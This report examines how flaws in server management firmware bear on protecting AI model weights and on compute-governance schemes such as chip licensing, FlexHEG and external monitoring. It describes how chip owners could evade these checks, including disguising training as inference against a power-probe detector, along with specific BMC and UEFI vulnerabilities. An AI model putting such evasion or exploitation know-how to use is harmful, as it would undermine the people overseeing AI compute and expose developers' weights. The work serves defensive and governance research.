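# Firmware insecurity as a weak point for AI model weight security and compute governance

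## Server management firmware and what is thought to depend on it

Firmware is software that a hardware component stores and runs itself, below the operating system. Nearly every part of a modern server contains some. The most powerful firmware usually belongs to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that lets administrators control the machine over a network, even when it is switched off. AI companies train and run their models on such servers, and two efforts to make AI safer depend on them: protecting trained models against theft, and compute governance, which would set or verify rules on AI by controlling the chips and datacenters it needs. Much management firmware has known flaws, and how far each effort depends on that firmware is an open question.

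### Several computers in one box

NVIDIA's DGX B300, an AI server, has the usual layout. According to its user guide (NVIDIA, 2025), it draws about 14.5 kW and contains eight GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), two Intel processors, at least 2 TB of memory, two DPUs (a type of network card), and a BMC on its own replaceable module.

Engineers call the Intel processors and their operating system the host. The host starts jobs, fetches data and sends work to the GPUs. Whoever uses the server normally controls the host, either an AI company using its own hardware or a customer renting the whole machine from a cloud provider.

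The GPUs, each with 288 GB of fast memory, sit on a separate tray. They run firmware supplied by NVIDIA and take their day-to-day instructions from the host. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* also lists firmware for two other parts on that tray: the NVSwitches, which link the GPUs, and the HMC, a second management controller. Administrators can update these parts from the host's operating system, or over the BMC's network interface without involving the host. A few components, including security chips that NVIDIA calls ERoTs, switch to new firmware only after someone cuts the mains power to the whole machine.

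A DPU, or data processing unit, is a network card with its own processor and software. NVIDIA writes that its BlueField DPU "resembles a server embedded within the server itself". In the mode NVIDIA recommends, software on the host has no direct access to the DPU. A cloud provider can therefore run its network and storage services on the DPU, out of reach of the customer who controls the host. The BlueField also has its own baseboard management controller (BMC), which can restart the card and load its start-up software.

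Whoever operates the hardware normally controls the server's main BMC. In a rented machine this is the cloud provider, so the customer may have full control of the host but not of the BMC beneath it.

Larger systems contain more of these parts. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX GB200, a rack that joins 72 GPUs into one system, describes 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray has a BMC and two DPUs with their own BMC connections, and each switch tray has a BMC, for a total of 63 per rack. The rack also has HMCs and controllers in the power shelves. One management network reaches the compute trays, the switches and the power supply.

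### What a BMC can do

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) defines BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from a computer's operating system and firmware and allow remote control even after shutdown. The controls listed in NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* illustrate this for a current AI server. An administrator who logs in can turn the machine on and off, open a remote console that works like a keyboard and screen plugged into the machine, install firmware, manage user accounts, view or erase the system's logs, and see the identity and firmware version of every GPU. *Lights Out*, HD Moore's 2026 presentation on BMC security, adds that the controller can present the host with a virtual disk and have it boot from that disk.

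A BMC gives control over how the host starts and which firmware it runs, and the host directs the GPUs. No control on NVIDIA's list reads GPU memory.

A BMC can do all this at any time because its power and software are separate from the host's. It has its own processor, memory, storage chip and user accounts, and typically its own copy of Linux. A standby power line feeds it as soon as the server receives mains current, so it is listening on the network before any host firmware runs. It stays on when the host shuts down and stops only when the server is unplugged. The DGX B300, for example, has twelve power supplies and needs three to start. With fewer than three working, administrators can use only the BMC.

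Because the BMC's firmware is stored on a separate chip, an infection there survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the host's disk. Updating the BMC's firmware should help, but the update is hard to confirm because, as Moore points out, the controller itself reports which version it is running, and one implant found in 2021 faked the upgrade.

The BMC and the host are not fully separate, however, and control of one can bring some control over the other. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, describe several connections between them, which the BMC needs to monitor hardware and update firmware. Moore shows that on many servers, software with full rights on the host can administer the BMC without a BMC password, and that on some, the BMC can read and write part of the host's memory without the operating system noticing.

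Whether outsiders can reach a BMC depends on how the network is set up. NVIDIA advises owners to put the BMC on an isolated management network, or at least behind a firewall on a separate subnet, and to change the default password before connecting it to anything unsecured. Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, makes each management network reachable only from within its own datacenter and routes administrators through controlled entry points. Isolation is harder on some boards, which send management traffic through the host's own network port. In Moore's account, this leaves the BMC behind access rules written for the server.

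Server management firmware often comes from a third party rather than the server's owner or manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes BMCs as relying on third-party firmware and often running outside the systems that security teams monitor. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 flaws in one such package from AMI, which supplies firmware to many server makers. Cloudflare complained that proprietary firmware is hard to inspect and maintain, and decided to move to the open-source OpenBMC. When the US National Security Agency issued its guidance (NSA, 2023), Neal Ziring, its technical director for cybersecurity, said that operators frequently overlook effective defences for these controllers.

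### Model weights and the levels of protection

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The research organisation RAND (2024) chose to focus on protecting them because they are the product of everything expensive in AI development. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and took thousands of GPU-years, on top of the data and research. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer cannot monitor how the copy is used or withdraw it.

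Operators can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, and the DGX B300's data drives encrypt themselves. But a chip has to compute on the weights, and *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards agency NIST, notes that data encrypted in storage is still decrypted and vulnerable while in use. While an AI model is in use, its weights are mainly in the fast memory attached to the GPUs, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft. The weights commonly pass through the host's main memory on the way there. RAND estimated that the largest models of 2024 were terabytes in size, and the GPUs in a single DGX B300 have 2.3 TB of memory in total, so a few servers, sometimes one, can contain a complete and readable copy.

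How well a developer should protect that copy depends on who wants it, so RAND defined five security levels by the type of attacker and the expected outcome. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, including hackers who try the same attack on everyone. SL2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, which the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. At SL5 a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes everything below it. RAND also recommended measures for each level after interviewing about thirty experts, who largely agreed on the measures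 for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply over those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024.

### Checking what a machine runs

Several techniques can keep altered firmware from running, or at least expose it. In secure boot, each stage of the start-up process runs only if its digital signature is valid. The checking begins with a component called the root of trust, whose correct behaviour must be assumed. Bartock and colleagues recommend keeping it as small as possible. Building it into unchangeable hardware makes it harder to tamper with, but nobody can repair a mistake in it afterwards.

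A signature check stops unapproved software from running but doesn't show an outsider which software ran. To record that, each boot stage measures the next by computing a cryptographic fingerprint (hash) that changes if the software changes. In attestation, the device sends these measurements in a signed report, and someone elsewhere can compare them with the values they expect. A company might, for example, release the key to its encrypted weights only to a server whose report matches.

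Confidential computing is meant to protect data while it is being processed, which disk encryption does not do, by running the work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator and host software cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND called it nascent and not ready for production. RAND lists it as an SL4 measure.

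All of these must take the BMC into account. A host's secure boot covers the host's own start-up, but Chamorro and Weekly point out that the BMC starts separately and often earlier, when the server first receives electricity. Cloudflare planned to extend signature checks to the BMC for this reason. Bartock and colleagues warn more generally that when a protection is itself firmware, an attacker who can exploit the firmware can most likely bypass the protection the same way.

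### Compute governance, and the owner as attacker

Compute governance focuses on chips because AI software is easy to copy and hard to find, while the chips that large models need are physical objects, made by few companies and installed in buildings that use a lot of power. A government can restrict who buys these chips, as the United States does with export controls. Some proposals would go further and use hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into chips or servers that report on, verify or limit how they are used. Such a mechanism might confirm which country a chip is in, record how much computing it has done, or stop it from working without a valid licence. These proposals depend on a remote party being able to trust what the hardware reports.

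Commercial datacenters already use a mild form of location verification. Bartock and colleagues describe servers that carry a location tag. A security chip stores the tag's fingerprint and includes it in the attestation report, so that scheduling software can keep regulated data within the right borders. This relies on the operator, who sets the tag and wants it to be correct. The tag would give little assurance to a regulator who suspected the operator.

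One question is whether someone can steal model weights through firmware. The attacker in this case is an outsider, or an insider with limited rights. The server's owner is trying to prevent the theft, so they want the management network isolated, default passwords removed and updates installed. Firmware is only one way to steal weights. RAND counts 38 attack methods in nine categories, from guessed passwords to bribery, and warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another.

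The second question is whether a chip's owner can use firmware to evade a rule. This attacker already has the administrator's password, keeps the machine in a private building and can work on it for as long as it takes. Isolating the management network does not stop an owner who has access to it, and the owner can decline an update that would fix a vulnerability they could exploit. RAND's scale does not cover this attacker because it ranks defences against theft. If a rule is enforced only by firmware, an owner who controls that firmware can decide whether the rule is enforced.

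When a developer rents servers from a cloud provider or installs its model on a customer's premises, its weights sit in a machine that another organisation owns. That organisation could try to steal the weights, and it holds the BMC password. RAND includes customers' premises among the environments where developers need to protect weights. Confidential computing is designed for such cases and treats the machine's own operator as untrusted.

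## What chip-governance and weight-protection designs ask of firmware

Most proposals for governing AI through its chips rely on firmware, but few rely on the BMC. Most depend instead on the accelerator firmware, which the chip's manufacturer signs, or on a separate security processor added for the purpose. The BMC matters more for protecting weights, because it can change how the host starts, and on a server without confidential computing, whoever controls the host can copy the weights.

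Firmware is also only one of the proposed tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven provide for on-site inspectors. Four include checks built into the chips, and the same four include checks by external devices. Three include licences that the chip's firmware enforces.

### Licences that the chip checks itself

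Under offline licensing, an AI chip stops working unless its owner regularly supplies a new licence from a regulator. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request the licence separately and load it as a small file. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and RAND both proposed the idea in reports published in January 2024. In RAND's version, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND noted that NVIDIA's H100 GPU already had some of the necessary parts, including secure boot, attestation and keys fixed in the chip at manufacture. CNAS expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and thought another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

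*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a faster route, a firmware update that could also reach chips already sold. Petrie guesses that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and expects the work to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. The regulator signs each licence with a private key. A licence identifies one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about eight days.

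When the chip starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then looks for a licence that names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, and carries the regulator's valid signature. If it finds one, it records the number permanently, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and adds the cycles it grants to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and the chip halts when it reaches zero until the firmware finds another licence.

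The licensing mechanism depends on the accelerator firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, the meter and the instruction to halt. Petrie accepts that an owner who could load different firmware would escape the mechanism. If the regulator's private key leaked, owners could write their own licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because a thief or a dishonest employee could use it to approve firmware with no licence check.

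Signatures do not protect against flawed firmware that the manufacturer has approved. Rollback protection lets the manufacturer retire an old release by raising a minimum version number, which is stored in the chip and can never go down. But the number rises only when someone updates the chip. Petrie warns that one flawed release could therefore remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. Since some owners would rather not update, Petrie suggests making updates a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty and of future purchases, and using attestation to confirm that owners comply.

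The BMC is not involved in the licence check. It can deliver new firmware to the GPUs in some servers, but a GPU with secure boot runs that firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. Someone who took over the BMC could switch the server off but could not forge a licence.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would move compliance checks out of the accelerator's firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt data, keep records and sign statements about them. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation,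 without revealing the exact figure. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

Whoever signs the guarantee processor's firmware controls the rules that it enforces. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would sign it, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. They propose that if an owner refused updates, the processor would block the AI chip after, say, three months without new firmware. If someone subverted the processor, its signed statements could not be trusted and its rules would no longer be enforced. The design would therefore have to be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

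A companion report by Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers where this processor could come from. Building it into new AI chips would give the best security, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. It would be quicker to reprogram or replace a part that servers already contain, such as the BMC. In some servers the BMC sits on a plug-in module, which an operator could swap for a FlexHEG version without disturbing the AI chips. The module already receives information such as the board's power use, but it is not on the main path that data take to the AI chip, so Petrie and Aarne think an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

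Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock" design, in which the guarantee processor sits directly on the data path. Since all data and instructions pass through it, it can treat the AI chip as a black box, and nobody has to trust the accelerator firmware. But the processor would have to keep up with the chip's traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB a second with its own memory, 900 GB a second with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 GB a second over its connection to the wider network. They estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. The network card is the easiest place to put an interlock, but a processor there can directly observe only the traffic between servers.

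### Chips that report on themselves

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification by which one state could check how another uses thousands of AI chips. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, namely network taps and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built.

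In the on-chip layer, the AI chips sign certificates that record which code, data and model they ran. Secure boot has to guarantee that the recording software is always present on both the AI chips and the host's processors. A subverted chip could issue false certificates or leave some out.

The hardware vendor normally decides which firmware secure boot will accept. In a treaty between rivals, the vendor may be helping its own government to cheat, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could take over this authority by having the vendor's keys revoked. Malicious firmware might also hide its own changes, because firmware reports on itself. To catch this, inspectors might have to take chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first start-up code.

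Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms "will likely have irreparable design flaws" that let chip owners bypass them. They also say existing mechanisms might turn out to be secure enough. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but usually not flaws in the hardware or in start-up code burned into the chip. Replacing four million H100s instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

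### Weights in an ordinary server

With confidential computing, the owner of the weights should not have to trust the machine's operator or its BMC. The owner still relies on the chip makers, whose signed firmware helps create the protected area. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

Without confidential computing, network cards can encrypt data that leaves each server. Petrie and Aarne point to Amazon's Nitro system, which uses its own cards to isolate customers' virtual machines. Encryption stops someone who taps the cable from reading the data, but whoever controls the host can still read the decrypted copy. The security of the weights then depends on the host's operating system and accounts, its start-up firmware, the BMC, and the locks and guards around the building. The claim that security rests on management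 firmware is largely right in this setup, because the BMC can replace what the host runs.

Petrie and colleagues describe a FlexHEG rule that would let weights leave a device only in encrypted form, which only approved devices could decrypt. The security of the weights would then depend on the guarantee processors' firmware. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker who compromised one device could use its keys to read or forge data from the devices that send to it.

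### Watching the chip from outside

Other designs try to avoid trusting the chip's firmware by observing the chip with external devices. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier can fit these devices to chips already in use and can choose the devices' design and suppliers for security alone, whereas a GPU maker has to weigh security against speed. The devices may contain firmware too, but the chip's owner does not supply it.

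Network taps would capture the most data on the links between individual GPUs, but those links are proprietary and very fast, and Baker and colleagues consider taps there very difficult to add. Taps between servers are easier to add but capture less. Even so, storing everything would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds per tap, so the taps would have to record samples. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed showing from such data that a cluster had run only its declared work as an unsolved problem. Taps also conflict with weight protection, because if confidential computing encrypts the traffic between GPUs, a tap reveals little unless the owner shares the keys or turns off the encryption.

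*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids part of this problem by placing taps only on the wires between a cluster and the outside world. It aims to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the cluster. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, and the taps compute a hash of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator must send it to a facility that checks it without exposing it. A gateway device removes hidden signals that the hashes would miss, such as messages encoded in the timing of packets. The two sides need no processor that both trust, and they jointly generate any random numbers they need. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers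 for a few months. The method does not reveal what happens inside the cluster, and it covers only the wires that carry taps.

Power measurements show more of what the chip is doing. A GPU reports its own power use, but the operator's software reads out those figures and could forge or replay them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and other work, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before.

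Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference, using four strategies and 680 further recordings. They tested the detector on each strategy after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training runs for three of the strategies. The fourth strategy hid brief updates to a small part of the model among ordinary inference, and the detector caught 48% to 88% of these runs, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the short dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. Disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with openly training the whole model.

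These are strong results for such short recordings, but they come from one GPU and a few evasion strategies. An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, using the chip's own power and activity readings, averaged 98.2% across twenty families of evasion but fell to 42.6% on the hardest. An operator who knew the detector well might likewise evade the probe better than the tested strategies did. The probe also needs physical access to each machine it monitors, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site.

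*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for a verifier that trusts neither the host nor the GPU. In the most practical one, the verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data. It then sends challenges at unpredictable times, and the GPU has to read data from all over that block to compute each answer. If the owner has moved the data out to make room for other work, the answer arrives late. On an H100, moving the data out delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, and running a language model with 72 billion parameters alongside the test caused a visible delay.

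This memory test uses little power, but legitimate work can't use the 60 GB either. Three other tests give the GPU continuous puzzles and check for slower answers. They use more power, and at least two of them noticeably slow legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, missed-detection rates or formal thresholds. They also accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one under test. The results can therefore suggest that a chip is busy, but they do not identify the work or prove which chip did it.

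Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether methods outside the chip could cover every case. Their fallback needs no firmware. If all chips are in monitored buildings and inspectors cannot resolve a doubt, the operator cuts the power.

### What each design depends on

The table lists the designs by the component that must be trustworthy. Only two depend directly on the BMC: the version of FlexHEG that uses the BMC module, and weights on a server without confidential computing. The on-chip layer depends on it indirectly, because its records depend on trustworthy host software.

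| Design | What must behave honestly | Who approves its firmware | What fails if someone subverts it | Role of the BMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing (Petrie) | Accelerator firmware | Chip manufacturer; the regulator signs the licences | The chip runs without a licence | None in the check |
| On-chip layer (Baker and colleagues) | Firmware and system software on accelerators and host processors | Normally the hardware vendors; possibly the verifier | Records of past work become false or incomplete | Indirect, through the host |
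| FlexHEG with its own processor (Petrie and colleagues) | Guarantee processor and enclosure | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | Statements become worthless and rules lapse | None |
| FlexHEG on the BMC module (Petrie and Aarne) | The module's firmware and the readings it receives | As for other FlexHEG versions, with the manufacturer's help | As above | Direct |
| Weights with confidential computing | Firmware of the GPU and the host's processor | Chip makers | Weights become readable | Meant to be untrusted |
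| Weights without confidential computing | Host software, host firmware and BMC | Server maker, its suppliers and the operator | Weights become readable | Direct |
| Taps at the cluster's edge (Cankaya and colleagues) | No processor that both sides must trust | Not applicable to a shared processor | Data could leave without a record | None |
| Power probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | The verifier's probe and classifier | The verifier | Training passes as permitted work | None |
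| Timing and memory tests (Monfared and colleagues) | The verifier's own computer and clock | The verifier | A busy chip appears idle | None |

Dependence on firmware could grow if regulators took shortcuts, for example by accepting a BMC's list of the GPUs in a server as evidence of where chips are.

### An owner with the hardware in hand

An owner is harder to defend against than a remote thief, because an owner can open the server, attach instruments to the board and practise on spare chips without anyone noticing. The H100's security features were designed to keep apart customers who share a cloud provider's machines. Ansari quotes RAND's 2024 report on chip mechanisms as saying that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

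Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence costs would mostly look for logical errors, such as weak secure boot or a mistake in the licence check, and good signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also use physical methods, such as disturbing a chip's voltage during a check, but only on selected chips. States have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits, but Ansari thinks it economically implausible to do this individually to thousands of chips. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

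Ansari therefore argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. It should make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two tiers. For states, it should leave evidence that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers, still lists protection against tampering, potentially by states, as an open problem. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

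The cost of attacking each chip determines whether an owner could cheat with a whole datacenter or only with a few chips. Physical attacks usually have to be repeated on each chip, but a firmware flaw, once found, may work on thousands of identical chips, so strong enclosures would not make up for weak firmware. Petrie gives priority to defending against cheap attacks that can be reused across chips.

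Ansari also graded 20 governance mechanisms by readiness, from deployable now to speculative. Inspections, export controls and cloud providers' billing records are ready, and none needs a new chip function. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant metering and hardware off-switches, still require research.

These grades describe designs and published prototypes, so they cannot show how secure a finished product would be. Petrie's judgement that the H100 could support offline licensing relied on a short passage in NVIDIA's product brief, which did not specify how much protected memory was left for recording used licences. Finished products have often had flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware security academics told them that chip companies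 rarely ask leading outside laboratories to try to break their products.

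## Flaws that researchers found in management firmware

Server makers publish much of their management firmware for download, so researchers can test it without being invited to. Since 2013 they have described attacks on BMCs from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI, and on the open-source OpenBMC. Many of the flaws give an intruder full control of the BMC, and a few extend to the host. For most of them, the attacker has to log in first. None of the studies below reports copying a model's weights.

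The access that a flaw requires matters as much as its effect. Anyone who can send network traffic to a BMC can exploit a flaw that needs no login. Flaws that need an administrator's login can also be serious. Administrators can do almost anything with a BMC, but they are not supposed to be able to install firmware that the manufacturer did not sign. If a flaw removes this limit, an attacker with a stolen administrator password can keep control after the owner changes it.

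### AMI's firmware, used by many brands

NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, presented its analysis of an AMI firmware package in 2023. The team had no source code and reverse-engineered an image taken from a device. It wrote working attacks for nine of the 18 flaws it found.

Attackers could exploit the most serious flaw without logging in. The code that handled login attempts copied input of any length into a fixed-size area of memory, so an outsider could overwrite the memory beyond it and run their own program on the controller. Modern systems have several standard defences against this kind of error, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses. The firmware had none of the defences NVIDIA's researchers checked for, and they wrote that the attack was not difficult.

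Other flaws required a login and let users bypass limits on what they could do. One undocumented function gave access to the database of usernames and passwords. The passwords were encrypted, but the firmware stored the keys beside them. Another function let a user read and change the memory of a running program on the controller.

From the BMC, the team gained control of the host's operating system without a password for it. Secure Boot, the standard form of secure boot on servers, was off on the test machine. NVIDIA writes that an intruder could have turned it off through the BMC anyway, unless the owner had set a password on the host's start-up settings. The team also found that the BMC could write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware, and used this to disable Secure Boot in a test. The host's signature checks on such a machine can't be relied on if the BMC is compromised.

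AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated the release with its customers. NVIDIA published its own CVE numbers in parallel so that its own customers could act before AMI's process finished. In its post, NVIDIA cites the DGX H100, an AI server, as an example of a system that relies on a baseboard management controller (BMC).

In 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, reported another AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085. The flaw is in Redfish, a newer management interface that works like a web service, and it lets an attacker bypass the login. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, an attacker could then control the server, install malware, tamper with firmware or damage components by changing their voltage. Eclypsium also warned that an intruder might force all the controllers on one management network into an endless reboot loop that operators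 could not stop.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo. Some NVIDIA devices also contain AMI's BMC firmware, but NVIDIA was not among the confirmed cases. AMI released a patch, which the server makers then had to build into their own updates. The flaw resembled one that Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023, and when the new flaw was reported, it was unclear whether the earlier fix had been incomplete. Attackers later exploited the 2025 flaw.

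### Supermicro's signature checks and settings

Supermicro makes many of the servers that AI companies use. Its BMCs check a digital signature before they accept new firmware. In 2025, the firmware-security company Binarly disclosed two vulnerabilities that bypass this check, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. In both, the controller relied on information inside the new firmware image to decide which parts of the image to check, so an altered image could pass as genuine.

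Two flaws in Supermicro's baseboard management controllers (BMCs), CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, let an attacker with administrator rights on the BMC gain lasting control of it. CVE-2025-7937 bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA's offensive security team had reported. CVE-2025-6198 let an attacker bypass the BMC's root of trust. Supermicro released corrected firmware for both.

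These two flaws bear directly on weight protection because they affect signature checks, which should limit the damage from the other flaws. Updating or reinstalling a BMC's firmware can remove an intruder when signature checks work, but if the checks accept altered firmware, the owner may have to replace the storage chip or rewrite it directly to be sure the intruder is gone.

Hoang Bui found a command injection flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware while working on the red team at CoreWeave, which tests the security of the company's systems by attacking them. CoreWeave rents GPUs to AI developers. The flaw, CVE-2025-12006, became public in June 2026 and scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The controller could run text entered in its email settings as commands. An attacker needed administrator rights to exploit the flaw, and could then crash the controller, run any program on it or compromise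 it permanently.

In its notice, Supermicro lists 23 affected boards and the firmware version that fixes each, and says it knows of no malicious use. One of the boards, the H14DSG-OM, appears from its name to be the successor to the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro uses in a server for AMD's AI accelerators.

### The controller next to the accelerator

AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator that competes with NVIDIA's GPUs, has a Satellite Management Controller. Like the HMC in NVIDIA's servers, this is a second controller that manages the accelerators rather than the whole machine. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) lists three flaws in it. All three involve poorly checked Redfish commands and require an attacker who already has privileges on the system. Two could crash the management software, and the third could delete files and so corrupt data. AMD rated one of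 the crash flaws high severity and the other two flaws medium.

The fix came in a new GPU firmware bundle, separate from the updates for the server's main board, so an owner who updated only the main board would have left the flaws in place.

The bulletin describes no flaw that would let an attacker read the accelerators' memory or load unapproved accelerator firmware. These flaws threaten the availability of an AI server more than the secrecy of its weights. They would matter more to a regulator who relied on such a controller to report on the chips, because the reports could stop or the controller's files could disappear.

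### An 18-year-old flaw in the host's start-up code

The host has its own firmware, called UEFI, which starts the main processor and performs Secure Boot. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, open-source code maintained by the TianoCore project. In October 2026 TianoCore disclosed CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over the network, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

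The flaw is a memory overflow, like the most serious one in AMI's login code. An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time when it is starting up that way. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that a crash is the only certain result. To run a program, the attacker also has to know exactly which firmware build the target uses. Google's researchers did this in a laboratory, and their test machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled.

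Bartock and colleagues had warned that attackers can bypass a protection implemented in firmware by exploiting that firmware, and this flaw is an example. An administrator checking the settings would have seen Secure Boot switched on.

The error dates from April 2008, and a change in November 2010 carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that nobody noticed the flaw during four later revisions, review by auditors, or automated tests that feed a program malformed input. The package that contains it has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In January 2024 researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among its unmaintained packages in need of attention.

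Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. The system compares candidate flaws, removes duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach each one before an engineer looks at it. An unreleased Anthropic model also found the flaw in early September by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools. The model wrote a fix, tests and detection rules, which Anthropic's researchers checked before passing the fix to the maintainers.

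TianoCore merged a fix on 15 October. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), no attacks had been reported by early December, although attack code was public. The flaw does not expose servers that start from their own disks or servers that are already running. Harper (2026) adds in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that an attacker would need some inside knowledge of the target's hardware.

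AI datacenters are still a plausible target because operators use network boot to install or reinstall many servers at once. A cloud provider may reinstall a machine this way whenever it passes to a new customer. The risk then depends on who else can reach the provider's installation network.

### Moore's search through 40 vendors' firmware

Each of the studies above examined one product or one piece of code. In 2026 Moore tried to cover the whole field, using AI models for much of the reading. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors of BMCs and other remote-management devices, such as network-connected power units. Ordinary tools could fully unpack firmware from 33 of the vendors without any secret keys.

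Software then translated the firmware back into something close to source code, and several AI models read the same files. Moore used agreement among the models to filter out noise. He ran parts of the firmware in emulation and tested some findings on nine physical servers, which covered five server models from two vendors. In one month the work used 38 billion tokens, of which the AI models wrote 161 million and read the rest.

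Unpacking and analysing firmware took only 5% of the tokens. Measuring how many devices in the field had the flaws took half, and reproducing the flaws took 14%. Checking leads took more tokens than finding them because many were wrong. Moore recorded 620 leads and 396 failed experiments. Of five false leads he gives as examples, three reached a draft advisory and two went to a vendor, with caveats.

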